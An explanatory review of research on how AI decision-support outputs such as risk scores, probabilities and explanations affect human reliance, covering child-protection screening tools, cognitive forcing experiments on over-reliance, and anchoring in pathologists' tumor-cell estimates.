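# How AI-generated numbers and explanations influence human decisions

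## What AI systems show decision-makers, and how reliance is measured

AI decision support is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation about a case and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals, banks, courts and welfare agencies use it, and it very often shows them a number, sometimes with an explanation. Researchers study how these outputs change people's decisions, and above all whether people can tell when to follow the software and when to overrule it. Psychologists had long studied how people take advice from one another. Experiments with an AI model as the adviser surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025).

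At a child protection agency in Colorado, teams of about five social workers go through new reports of suspected abuse or neglect on weekday mornings and choose which families to investigate. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes how the team hears the allegation, and then someone, usually the supervisor, looks up the family in a prediction tool. One sample screen shows a household whose three children have scores of 16, 15 and 17 on a scale from 1 to 20. The highest score is displayed most prominently, as "Referral Risk Category 17".

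The tool predicts whether the agency will remove a child from home into foster care within two years. A small chart in the corner of the same screen gives the predicted chance of removal at each score: under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The child with a score of 17 therefore has a predicted chance somewhere between 14% and 48%, though a newcomer might well read 17 out of 20 as a danger of 85%. The workers knew that the chance did not rise in a straight line with the score, but in their meetings they appear to have discussed only the score.

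### Five kinds of output

AI systems show decision-makers several kinds of numbers that look similar on a screen but mean quite different things. The Colorado screen combines a probability with a ranked score. Other systems show a point estimate, a confidence level attached to an answer, or an explanation that contains its own numbers.

A probability refers to a defined event, within a defined period, for a certain kind of case. The event is the easiest part to describe imprecisely. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the public web page for a similar tool in Pennsylvania, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". In the methodology report of the same name, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) define the event more narrowly, as a court-ordered removal from home. Harm and removal overlap, but a child can suffer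 harm that never comes to a court's attention. Vaithianathan and colleagues also trained the model only on referrals that the county had investigated.

A ranked score places a case among other cases but doesn't measure how high its risk is. In Allegheny County, each score from 1 to 20 covers 5% of the children referred, so a child with a 17 ranks above about 80% of them and below 15%. If removals became half as common for every child, the scores would stay the same. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that, in the tool's first version, about half of the highest-risk children entered foster care within two years if the county investigated, compared with 1% in the lowest-risk group.

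Designers often divide a ranking into named bands. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that when the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, its call screeners see the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number. The software preselects an investigation, which a supervisor can override. Such a band combines a prediction with a policy, so a family's label can change because the policy did. In 2019 the low-risk label required a score under 11 and no child younger than 12; by 2024 it allowed scores up to 12 and children as young as 7.

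A point estimate is a single value for an unknown quantity, such as a sale price of $310,000 for a house or a hospital stay of six days for a patient. It gives the model's best guess but not how far off that guess may be. A prediction of six days looks the same whether the model is typically off by half a day or by four days.

A confidence level applies to a single answer. When a system reports "Pneumonia, 85%", about 85% of the answers it gives with that confidence level should turn out right. For a yes-or-no question, confidence can restate a probability, so a 14% chance of removal becomes 86% confidence in "no removal". A track record gives the system's average accuracy over past answers. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), participants read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past.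 That average is the same however easy or hard the puzzle is.

A feature-based explanation lists the inputs behind an output, often with a weight for each, such as +0.21 for earlier referrals and −0.04 for mother's age. Each weight describes how far that input moved the model's output, usually compared with an average case. Readers can easily mistake the weights for statements about what causes the outcome. Deleting the earlier referrals from the county's database would lower the score without making the child any safer.

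### Calibration

Anyone with enough recorded outcomes can check whether a tool's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A single outcome is not enough to tell. For example, if a well-calibrated tool gives 50 children a 10% chance of entering foster care and another 50 a 40% chance, about 5 children in the first group and 20 in the second will enter it. If 10 and 40 do, the true risk was twice the stated risk in both groups, although the tool still ranked the groups correctly.

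Calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. In the well-calibrated case, 25 of the hundred children enter care, so a tool that gave all hundred a 25% chance would also be well calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone choose whom to visit. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a tool sorts children by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen child who later enters care has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who does not. The Colorado tool has an AUC of 0.76, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a ranked score can have a high AUC and still give a caseworker no idea of the actual risk unless it comes with the observed rate for each rank.

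### Following the AI when it is right, and when it is wrong

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong AI output. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct output in favor of one's own wrong answer. Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Designers hope this will lead to complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

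Total accuracy is a poor measure of reliance because people who rely on an AI differently can get the same score. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. Ana accepts every output and gets 80 right. Ben wrongly rejects 10 correct outputs but corrects 10 errors, so he also gets 80 right. Their over-reliance rates, the share of wrong outputs they accept, are 100% for Ana and 50% for Ben. Cleo wrongly rejects 20 correct outputs and catches no errors, so she has the same over-reliance rate as Ana but gets only 60 right.

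| | Correct outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Final accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Over-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Ben | 70 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Cleo | 60 | 20 | 60% | 80% | 100% |

Ana and Ben have the same accuracy, and Ben and Cleo agree with the AI equally often. Distinguishing all three requires separate counts for correct and wrong AI outputs.

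Ana and Ben get the same number right when the AI is 80% accurate, but their results differ if the AI gets better or worse. Suppose Ben still accepts 87.5% of correct outputs and half of the wrong ones. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, Ana's also drops to 60%, while Ben's drops to 72.5%. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, Ana's rises to 95% and Ben's to about 86%. Their tie at 80% is a coincidence, and it doesn't show complementarity because the AI alone also gets 80% right.

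### Advice at once, or an answer first

Ben might also have given the same 100 answers without seeing the AI's output. In that case, his 50% doesn't reflect reliance on the AI, and the 10 errors he "accepted" are mistakes that he and the AI happen to share. Only some experimental designs can detect this.

In the concurrent design, people see the case and the advice together and give one answer. Cohen and colleagues tested this design with 100 people in five groups of 20. Each person solved ten visual puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Because nobody answered before seeing the advice, the researchers could measure its effect only by comparing groups. Accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. The researchers also counted how often people accepted a correct AI answer, and how often they rejected a wrong one and found the solution themselves.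 With a written explanation from a language model, people accepted 84.2% of the correct answers and recovered from 16.2% of the errors. With a probability for each option, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. These rates imply similar total accuracies, about 57% and 60.5%. The differences in recovery were not statistically significant in groups this small.

In the sequential design, people answer first, then see the advice, and may revise their answer. Psychologists developed this design, called the judge-advisor system, to study how people use advice from other people. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people attempted puzzles, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. These figures compare the same people on the same puzzles.

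When researchers record a person's answer before showing the AI's, they can also measure reliance in more detail. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two.

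*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty used the sequential design, four used the concurrent one, and some used both. The studies differed in what they counted. Ten counted any wrong AI output that became the final answer as over-reliance. Another ten looked only at cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. They measured how often people who started out wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

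The choice between the two counts can reverse the conclusion. Suppose Ben's final answers were the same as his initial ones. The broader count puts his over-reliance at 50%. The narrower count puts it at zero, because he kept his answer in all 10 cases where he was right and the AI was wrong. On that count, he also failed to take good advice in all 10 cases where the AI was right and he was wrong.

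A probable drawback of the sequential design is that committing to an answer makes people think about the case before they see any advice, which many workplaces don't require. The Colorado teams fall somewhere in between, because they write down the details of a case before they look up the score but don't write down a decision.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance judges a decision by how it turned out. If a person is right half the time and an AI is right nine times in ten, following the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong, but the usual definition counts that as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when the two disagree. They compare this with the rate for an ideal decision-maker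 who has the same information. They then divide the person's loss relative to this ideal into the part that comes from following the AI too often or too rarely and the part that comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Ben's numbers illustrate the split. He and the AI disagree on 20 cases, and each is right in 10. If the cases hold enough information to show who is right, an ideal judge would score 90 by adding all 20 disputes to the 70 cases that both get right. Ben always keeps his own answer and scores 80, losing 10 points because he relies on the AI too little. Dina starts from the same first answers and follows the AI in half of the disputes, which is the ideal rate, but she picks them by coin toss. Her expected score is also 80, and her whole loss comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Ben needs a reason to listen to the AI, but urging Dina to follow it more or less often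 wouldn't improve her expected score, because she would still be choosing at random.

### Why trust is a separate measure

All these measures assume that an output is right or wrong, but a 14% chance of removal is neither for a single child. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, add that a risk score in child protection covers only one factor in the decision, so a worker can go against it and still trust it. For instance, Colorado law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history with the agency, so a worker who trusts the tool may still investigate a family with a low score.

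These measures are also harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that someone who works out a plan with a chatbot over many exchanges never makes a single decision to accept or reject its advice. That person may keep half of a reply, and the question may have no agreed right answer. The researchers' suggestions include measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final draft and recording whether people click through to the sources.

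Many researchers ask people how much they trust the system, which is simpler than measuring reliance. But the answers measure an attitude rather than behaviour, and Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. People sometimes use a tool they distrust because they have to, or to save time. In a third experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 people worked on logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants who saw the AI's probabilities rated their trust at 4.00 out of 5, and those who saw an explanation by a human expert rated theirs at 3.80, which was not a significant difference. Yet the participants who saw the probabilities accepted the AI's correct answers less often, 55.0% of the time against 68.3%.

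## What Buçinca and colleagues found and argued

Three papers that Zana Buçinca wrote with different groups of colleagues while a doctoral researcher at Harvard University are easy to confuse. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that people could trust one kind of explanation more and still catch fewer errors with it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. *Beyond End Predictions* (Buçinca, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2022) argues that designers should stop building decision support around a model's answer. It is a position paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and the conference website lists it as *Beyond Decision Recommendations*. It has no new data, so the experimental findings on over-reliance come from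 the two earlier papers.

### The 2020 study of explanations

Researchers often test an explanation with a proxy task, in which people read the explanation and predict what the AI will answer. In real use, people make their own decisions and can ignore the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues tested both kinds of task on crowdworkers, using the same 24 photographs of meals. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted whether the AI would put a meal's fat content above a given percentage. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them choose where it made mistakes.

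Participants saw two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized. Either could reveal that the AI was wrong. For example, the AI once mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the churros with the four example photographs could see the error.

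In the proxy task, people were right 64% of the time with either explanation, and they trusted the AI with the example photographs more. In the decision task, they trusted the AI with the ingredient lists more (3.68 out of 5, against 3.44), and 63% preferred it. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the lists. Because the question had two possible answers, people accepted 37% of the wrong outputs with photographs and 52% with lists. When the AI was right, the two explanations did about equally well. A designer relying on the trust ratings from the decision task would have chosen the worse explanation. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

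The study is weaker evidence on whether explanations cause over-reliance. Overall accuracy was 46% without AI, 68% with a bare recommendation and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation, so explanations helped on average. They also raised trust, from 3.17 to 3.56. But the paper reports accuracy on wrong recommendations only for people who saw one of the two kinds of explanation, not for the 19 who saw none. People without AI did slightly worse than a coin toss, so some of the wrong answers that matched the AI's were probably the participants' own mistakes.

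The researchers also watched 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs, as people in the proxy task had. The researchers suspected that having to talk made participants think harder about the explanations. One participant said that if the AI could recognize steak, then "the AI knows more about steak fat than I do". The inference is poor, because a system can recognize a steak without being able to estimate its fat content, but it shows how an explanation can make an AI seem competent.

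### Why people might not check an explanation

Buçinca and colleagues explain these results with dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions with fast mental shortcuts (System 1) and only some with slow, effortful analysis (System 2). The shortcuts usually work well, and experts depend on them too. But explanations help people catch an AI's errors only if they examine the explanation in each case, and people like to avoid that effort. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people instead form a general idea of how good the AI is and use it to decide when to follow its recommendations.

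On this account, a clearer explanation won't help much if nobody reads it closely, so the designer also has to get people to think. To do this, the researchers borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine. These are steps added when someone is making a decision, to make them think before accepting an answer. Doctors use checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a requirement to rule out an alternative, among others.

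The medical evidence for such steps is mixed. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave doctors and medical students ten cases designed to trigger common biases. Those who had to complete a checklist after each case solved 2.8 on average, and those without it solved 3.1, not a significant difference. Only 76 of the 300 recruits gave usable answers, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The checklist group didn't take significantly longer, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people simply clicked through the checklist. In separate interviews, doctors liked the tool and thought it helped them.

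### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited crowdworkers in the United States and analyzed data from 199 of them. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten, so a random guess would identify the ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get both parts right about 1% of the time.

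The simulated AI was right on 75% of the questions. Each time it was wrong, it had failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so it proposed replacing the one with the second most, which was low in carbohydrates.

The explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognized and its four best substitutes, each with two numbers. One was the estimated reduction in carbohydrates. The other was flavor similarity, which the researchers calculated from a database of flavor molecules. They divided the number of molecules that two ingredients share by the number found in at least one of them. For example, if two ingredients have 40 and 50 molecules and share 30, they have 60 different molecules between them and a similarity of 50%. The ranking used the harmonic mean of the two numbers, which is low if either number is low. A substitute that removes all the carbohydrates but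 has a similarity of only 10% gets 18%, compared with 55% for an ordinary average.

These numbers could all be accurate and the suggested swap could still be useless. Suppose the plate holds rice, chicken and carrots, and the AI misses the rice. It then proposes four substitutes for the carrots, with eight percentages. The percentages don't reveal the error, so a participant can catch it only by noticing that rice is missing from the list of recognized ingredients or by working out the answer from the photograph.

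There were six conditions. In one, participants had no AI. Two others used what the researchers considered ordinary designs:

- **Explanation:** the suggestion and its explanation appeared at once.
- **Uncertainty:** the same, plus the line "The AI is X% confident in its suggestion", which appeared only when the AI was uncertain.

The remaining three were forcing designs, all with the same explanation:

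- **On demand:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** participants gave an answer first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

Each person answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, usually with a different design in each, and the AI was wrong on three questions per block. The table pools the two ordinary designs into one group and the three forcing designs into another, as the main analysis did.

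| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Found the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed some other wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Got both parts right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Matched the AI on both parts | – | 30% | 26% |
| **On all questions** | | | |
| Found the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
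| Got both parts right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

On the same questions, about half of the people who had no AI found the right ingredient, compared with 8% of those who saw a wrong suggestion with an ordinary explanation. The wrong suggestions therefore seem to have led about four in ten people to miss an answer they would have found alone. Forcing closed nearly half of this gap and reduced agreement with the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. Both improvements over ordinary explanations were statistically significant.

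On the full two-part decision, over-reliance was 30% with ordinary explanations and 26% with forcing, which was not a significant difference. Many people who removed the ingredient the AI wrongly picked didn't choose its top-ranked substitute, so they hadn't matched its complete answer. The abstract's statement that forcing "significantly reduced overreliance" is true only of the first choice.

Forcing didn't improve overall performance either, although it helped when the AI was wrong. It seems to have led people to reject some good suggestions along with the bad ones. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the published averages imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and roughly 67% with forcing. If those rates held for other AIs, forcing would raise accuracy when the AI was right less than about 79%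 of the time and lower it when the AI was right more often. This is a rough estimate, and the experiment didn't vary the AI's accuracy, but these rates do predict roughly a tie at the 75% accuracy it used.

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have found the right ingredient 75% of the time, compared with 57% for people in the forcing conditions. Following the AI was therefore sensible for participants who couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Guo and colleagues make this objection to counting every accepted error as a failure of reliance.

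The confidence line had no detectable effect. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the two ordinary designs, or among the three forcing designs. This is weak evidence that the designs within each group are equivalent, because about 44 people on average used each design, and each person saw only three wrong suggestions with it. The confidence line also appeared only when the AI was uncertain, so we can infer little from this result about displays that give a confidence level for every answer.

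No condition offered a suggestion without an explanation. The experiment can therefore show that people often followed a wrong suggestion when it came with an explanation, but not that the explanation caused them to follow it.

The experiment also used a single task, with nothing at stake beyond a $3 bonus for the top performer in each batch. Buçinca and colleagues expect the findings to generalize because experts also use mental shortcuts, but they didn't test any experts. They excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited for choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate in more than 55% of questions. Those people got nothing right and were probably not trying, so removing them is reasonable, but a real workplace also has people who click through a tool without paying attention.

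### A trade-off with what people like

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design protects people from errors and how much they like it. The average ratings support this only modestly. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), a significant difference. Trust was lower with forcing than with ordinary explanations (3.72 against 3.91), as was willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. Ratings of difficulty were almost identical.

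The stronger support comes from correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse, and people who found the task more difficult found the right ingredient more often. But participants gave their ratings after finishing a block of questions, so someone who noticed the AI's mistakes would have scored better and then trusted it less, whatever the design. The correlations therefore don't show that people disliked a design because it made them think.

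### Need for Cognition

After the first block, participants answered four questions from the Need for Cognition scale, which measures how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The researchers worried that forcing might mostly help people who already like to think hard, so they split the participants at the median score and analyzed each half separately.

Across the designs with AI, high scorers found the right ingredient 67% of the time, compared with 44% for low scorers. But when the AI suggested the wrong ingredient and gave an ordinary explanation, high scorers removed that ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for low scorers. With forcing, high scorers still did so 57% of the time.

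Low scorers weren't better at catching the AI's errors. With ordinary explanations, both halves found the right ingredient in only 8% or 9% of these cases, but low scorers chose a wrong ingredient the AI hadn't suggested 38% of the time, compared with 16% for high scorers. A low over-reliance rate can therefore mean that someone is making other mistakes. High scorers may have paid more attention to the AI, which would have helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

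| When the AI was wrong | High scorers, ordinary | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, ordinary | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Got both parts right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helped high scorers more and could widen the gap between them and low scorers. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Forcing significantly improved both groups' ability to find the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points. High scorers also improved significantly on the other two measures, while low scorers' changes were smaller and not significant. But this difference in significance doesn't show that forcing helped high scorers more, and the paper reports no direct test of whether it did. Splitting people at the median also treats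 someone just above it the same as someone at the very top.

High scorers gained the most from the forcing designs but trusted them less than the ordinary ones (3.56 against 3.89) and were less willing to use them. Low scorers' ratings hardly changed, so Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this group might accept stricter forcing.

Later studies disagree about how much the trait matters. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, found no significant difference in accuracy between high and low scorers among 288 people judging loan applications. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that high scorers gained more from AI explanations than low scorers did. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment on psychiatric violence risk in which three forcing designs failed, especially among low scorers. Buçinca,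 Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that high scorers were more than twice as eager as low scorers to request help when it was optional. This is a problem for on-demand designs because some people may never ask for help.

### The 2022 argument

*Beyond End Predictions* moves from these experiments to a broad claim about design. An end prediction is an output that gives the answer to the decision, such as a diagnosis or a treatment, or the factor thought to settle it, such as a risk score. Buçinca and colleagues argue that designers use end predictions mainly because they are convenient: the data exist, a model can learn to predict the outcome, and designers build a tool around the model. They cite no study of how designers work for this claim, but the case for a different approach depends on whether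 end predictions serve people badly, not on why designers use them.

Their main evidence is that people with AI support rarely achieve complementarity, and the meal experiment fits this. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), one of the studies they cite for the failure of end predictions, found complementarity in three tasks. In one, people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, but people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time.

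The two experiments differ in how accurate people were compared with the AI. Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In the beer reviews, people also found many of the AI's mistakes easy to correct. In the meal task, people working without AI found the right ingredient 42% of the time and the AI found it 75% of the time, so people had much less to add. That gap may have contributed as much to the failure in the meal task as the use of an end prediction did.

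The next premise is that people over-rely on an AI more when it explains its recommendation than when it gives the recommendation alone, because they take the explanation as a sign of competence. The 2022 paper cites Bansal and colleagues and the 2020 meal study for this. The 2020 study supports the idea that explanations raise trust, but it doesn't report a comparison of over-reliance with and without them. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explaining the AI's top answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong in two of three tasks, and more accurate in the third. However, the comparison group saw the AI's confidence as well as its answer, not a bare recommendation. The premise may be right, but it rests on much less evidence than the two citations suggest.

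Buçinca and colleagues also argue that end predictions draw people's attention from the problem to the AI, so that people think and learn less. They rely mostly on *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022), in which participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fiber. Participants answered three questions about each food fact, one before any help, one with help and one afterward without it. Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved, so going from 60% to 70% correct counts as 0.25.

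In the first experiment, with 251 people, a recommendation with an explanation improved people's answers while they had it. But their learning score was 0.21, about the same as the 0.19 of people who got only simple feedback on whether they were right. In the second, 268 people answered before seeing the recommendation and explanation, and they also learned no more than the comparison group. In the third, 221 people saw only an explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", and had to work out the answer. They did better with the help and learned more, scoring 0.34 against 0.14 with simple feedback, and a replication confirmed this.

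These results support the claim about learning, at least over the few minutes the test lasted. They don't show that removing the recommendation reduces over-reliance, because the AI was always right. The researchers also wrote each explanation to contain the one fact that decided between the two meals, so it came close to giving the answer. A decision about a child who may be at risk at home, or a patient with several illnesses, may not depend on a single fact.

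The second experiment also complicates the dual-process account. In 2021, the "update" design was one of those that reduced agreement with the wrong ingredient, and the explanation was that it made people engage with the AI's reasoning. If so, they should have learned something from it. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may instead lead people to think harder about what they already know and stick to their own judgment. That would reduce over-reliance without making people better at judging the AI's advice, and they would also reject more good advice.

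Buçinca and colleagues also warn that people may lose skills in the long run if a tool keeps giving them answers. Their evidence for this comes from older research on automation. None of their own experiments followed anyone long enough to see them lose a skill they had practiced for years, which is different from failing to learn a new fact about avocados.

The 2022 paper therefore concludes that it may be promising to give people relevant information, or a synthesis of it, and leave the decision to them. Designers would first study what decision-makers find difficult and then choose what to provide, which could differ by task. They might also need new kinds of training data, with labels for the intermediate steps of a decision as well as its outcome. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* offers some direct support for separating information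 from advice. It found that a biased AI swayed clinicians and laypeople when it recommended an action, but not when it only flagged a feature of the case.

The argument is weakest for risk scores. The 2022 paper counts them as end predictions, but the 2020 and 2021 experiments tested a yes-or-no answer about fat and a suggestion to swap one ingredient for another. No participant saw the probability of a bad outcome and had to decide what to do about it. A risk score can also be the kind of information that the 2022 paper recommends. A social worker may weigh a 14% chance of removal alongside the allegation, the family's history and the help available. The score becomes an end prediction when the worker treats it as settling the matter, which depends on the workplace and the display as well as on the number. Grimon and Mills tested such a score on real child protection cases.

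In later work, Buçinca is less opposed to recommendations than the 2022 title suggests. Buçinca and colleagues (2026) trained a system to choose what kind of help to give for each decision, such as a recommendation with an explanation or an explanation alone. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants made more accurate decisions with this mixture than when they always got a recommendation with an explanation or always got only an explanation.

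## How a number pulls a person's estimate

Participants in the meal experiments could accept or reject a suggested ingredient. When the suggestion is a number, people can also move their own estimate partway toward it. Suppose a pathologist, a doctor who examines tissue, thinks that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumor cells and then sees an AI estimate of 60%. She can stay at 40%, switch to 60%, or settle on something like 52%. Final answers mostly fall between the two numbers, and psychologists have two explanations for this.

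### Anchoring or advice

Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls their later estimate toward it by more than the information it carries justifies. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, when they showed that even an irrelevant number drew people's estimates toward it. If a pathologist's estimate moves toward an AI's, anchoring is one explanation, and the other is that the pathologist is taking advice. The AI has examined the same sample, so its estimate is evidence that the pathologist would be wrong to ignore.

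A person who moves her estimate from 40 to 52 after seeing an AI's estimate may be treating it as evidence, anchoring on it, or both. If the AI's estimate justifies a move from 40 to 54 and she ends up at 58, only the last four points are due to anchoring.

To separate anchoring from advice-taking, researchers can show people a number they know to be random, which is worthless as advice but can still work as an anchor. With a real AI, they can check whether people give its good estimates more weight than its bad ones. They can also change when the number appears. An estimate of 60 gives a pathologist the same information whether she sees it before or after examining the sample, so if the order changes her answer, something besides that information is affecting her. Finally, they can compare how far the number moved her estimate with a benchmark for how far it should have.

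### Measuring the shift

Written as a formula, the weight of advice is

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A pathologist who changes her estimate from 40 to 52 after seeing an AI's estimate of 60 has moved 12 of the 20 points toward it, so her weight of advice is 0.6. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it.

The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. When the two are close, it can give extreme values: a person who starts at 59, sees 60 and ends at 62 scores 3. The weight is negative for people who move away from the advice and above 1 for people who overshoot it. Researchers often clip such values to 0 or 1, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues point out in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) that this can hide how strongly people reacted.

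Their alternative divides the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining between the new estimate and the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. A pathologist who estimates 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60, and drops to 20 scores 0.33, the same as one who moves a third of the way toward the AI's estimate.

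A mean weight of 0.5 can come from a group in which everyone moves halfway to the advice, or from one in which half the people ignore it and half copy it. The result also depends on how the weights are averaged. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people revised forecasts after seeing advice. The average weight on a human expert's advice was 0.44, but a regression on the pooled forecasts gave 0.55. The regression gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the person's first forecast.

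### How far a person should move

Suppose the pathologist and the AI are both right on average, and their errors are independent. Let σ_h and σ_a be the spreads (standard deviations) of her errors and the AI's. If she puts a weight w on the AI's estimate and 1 − w on her own, the expected squared error of the result is

(1 − w)²σ_h² + w²σ_a²

Raising w shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, which is where (1 − w)σ_h² = wσ_a². Solving for w gives

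w = σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_a²)

Suppose a person estimates 40 and an AI estimates 60. If the person's errors have a spread of 15 points and the AI's have a spread of 10, the best weight for the AI's estimate is 225 / (225 + 100), or 0.69. The person should move 69% of the way from 40 to 60 and answer about 54. The error of this combined estimate has a spread of 8.3 points, so it is more accurate than the AI's estimate alone, even though the AI is more accurate than the person.

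Independence is a strong assumption. A person and an AI looking at the same image may make the same mistake, for example by overcounting tumor cells because they are large. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight becomes

w = (σ_h² − ρσ_hσ_a) / (σ_h² + σ_a² − 2ρσ_hσ_a)

If her errors and the AI's have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI rises to 0.86 and the answer rises to about 57. Shared errors don't cancel when she averages, so she has less reason to include her own, less accurate estimate. At a correlation of two thirds, her estimate adds nothing and she should adopt the AI's. If she and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight is one half at any correlation short of 1, but averaging helps her less as the correlation rises.

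| Weight on the AI | Spread of final error, independent errors | Spread of final error, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the AI) | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.30 | 10.9 | 12.3 |
| 0.50 | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| 0.69 | 8.3 | 10.1 |
| 0.86 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| 1 (copies the AI) | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When a person's errors are independent of the AI's, averaging the two estimates is almost as accurate as giving each its ideal weight. A person who moves only 30% of the way toward the AI's estimate, which Rosbach and colleagues give as the typical figure in research on advice, would be more accurate if they copied the AI's estimate.

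### Pathologists estimating tumor cells

Rosbach and colleagues tested how far a number shifts pathologists' estimates of the share of tumor cells in a sample. This share matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumor cells. Pathologists usually estimate it by eye, and they often disagree.

The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of a pathology staff, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images without help. After a two-week break, they estimated it for the same images with a prediction from a working AI model, example images and marks on the cells the model had detected. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

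The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

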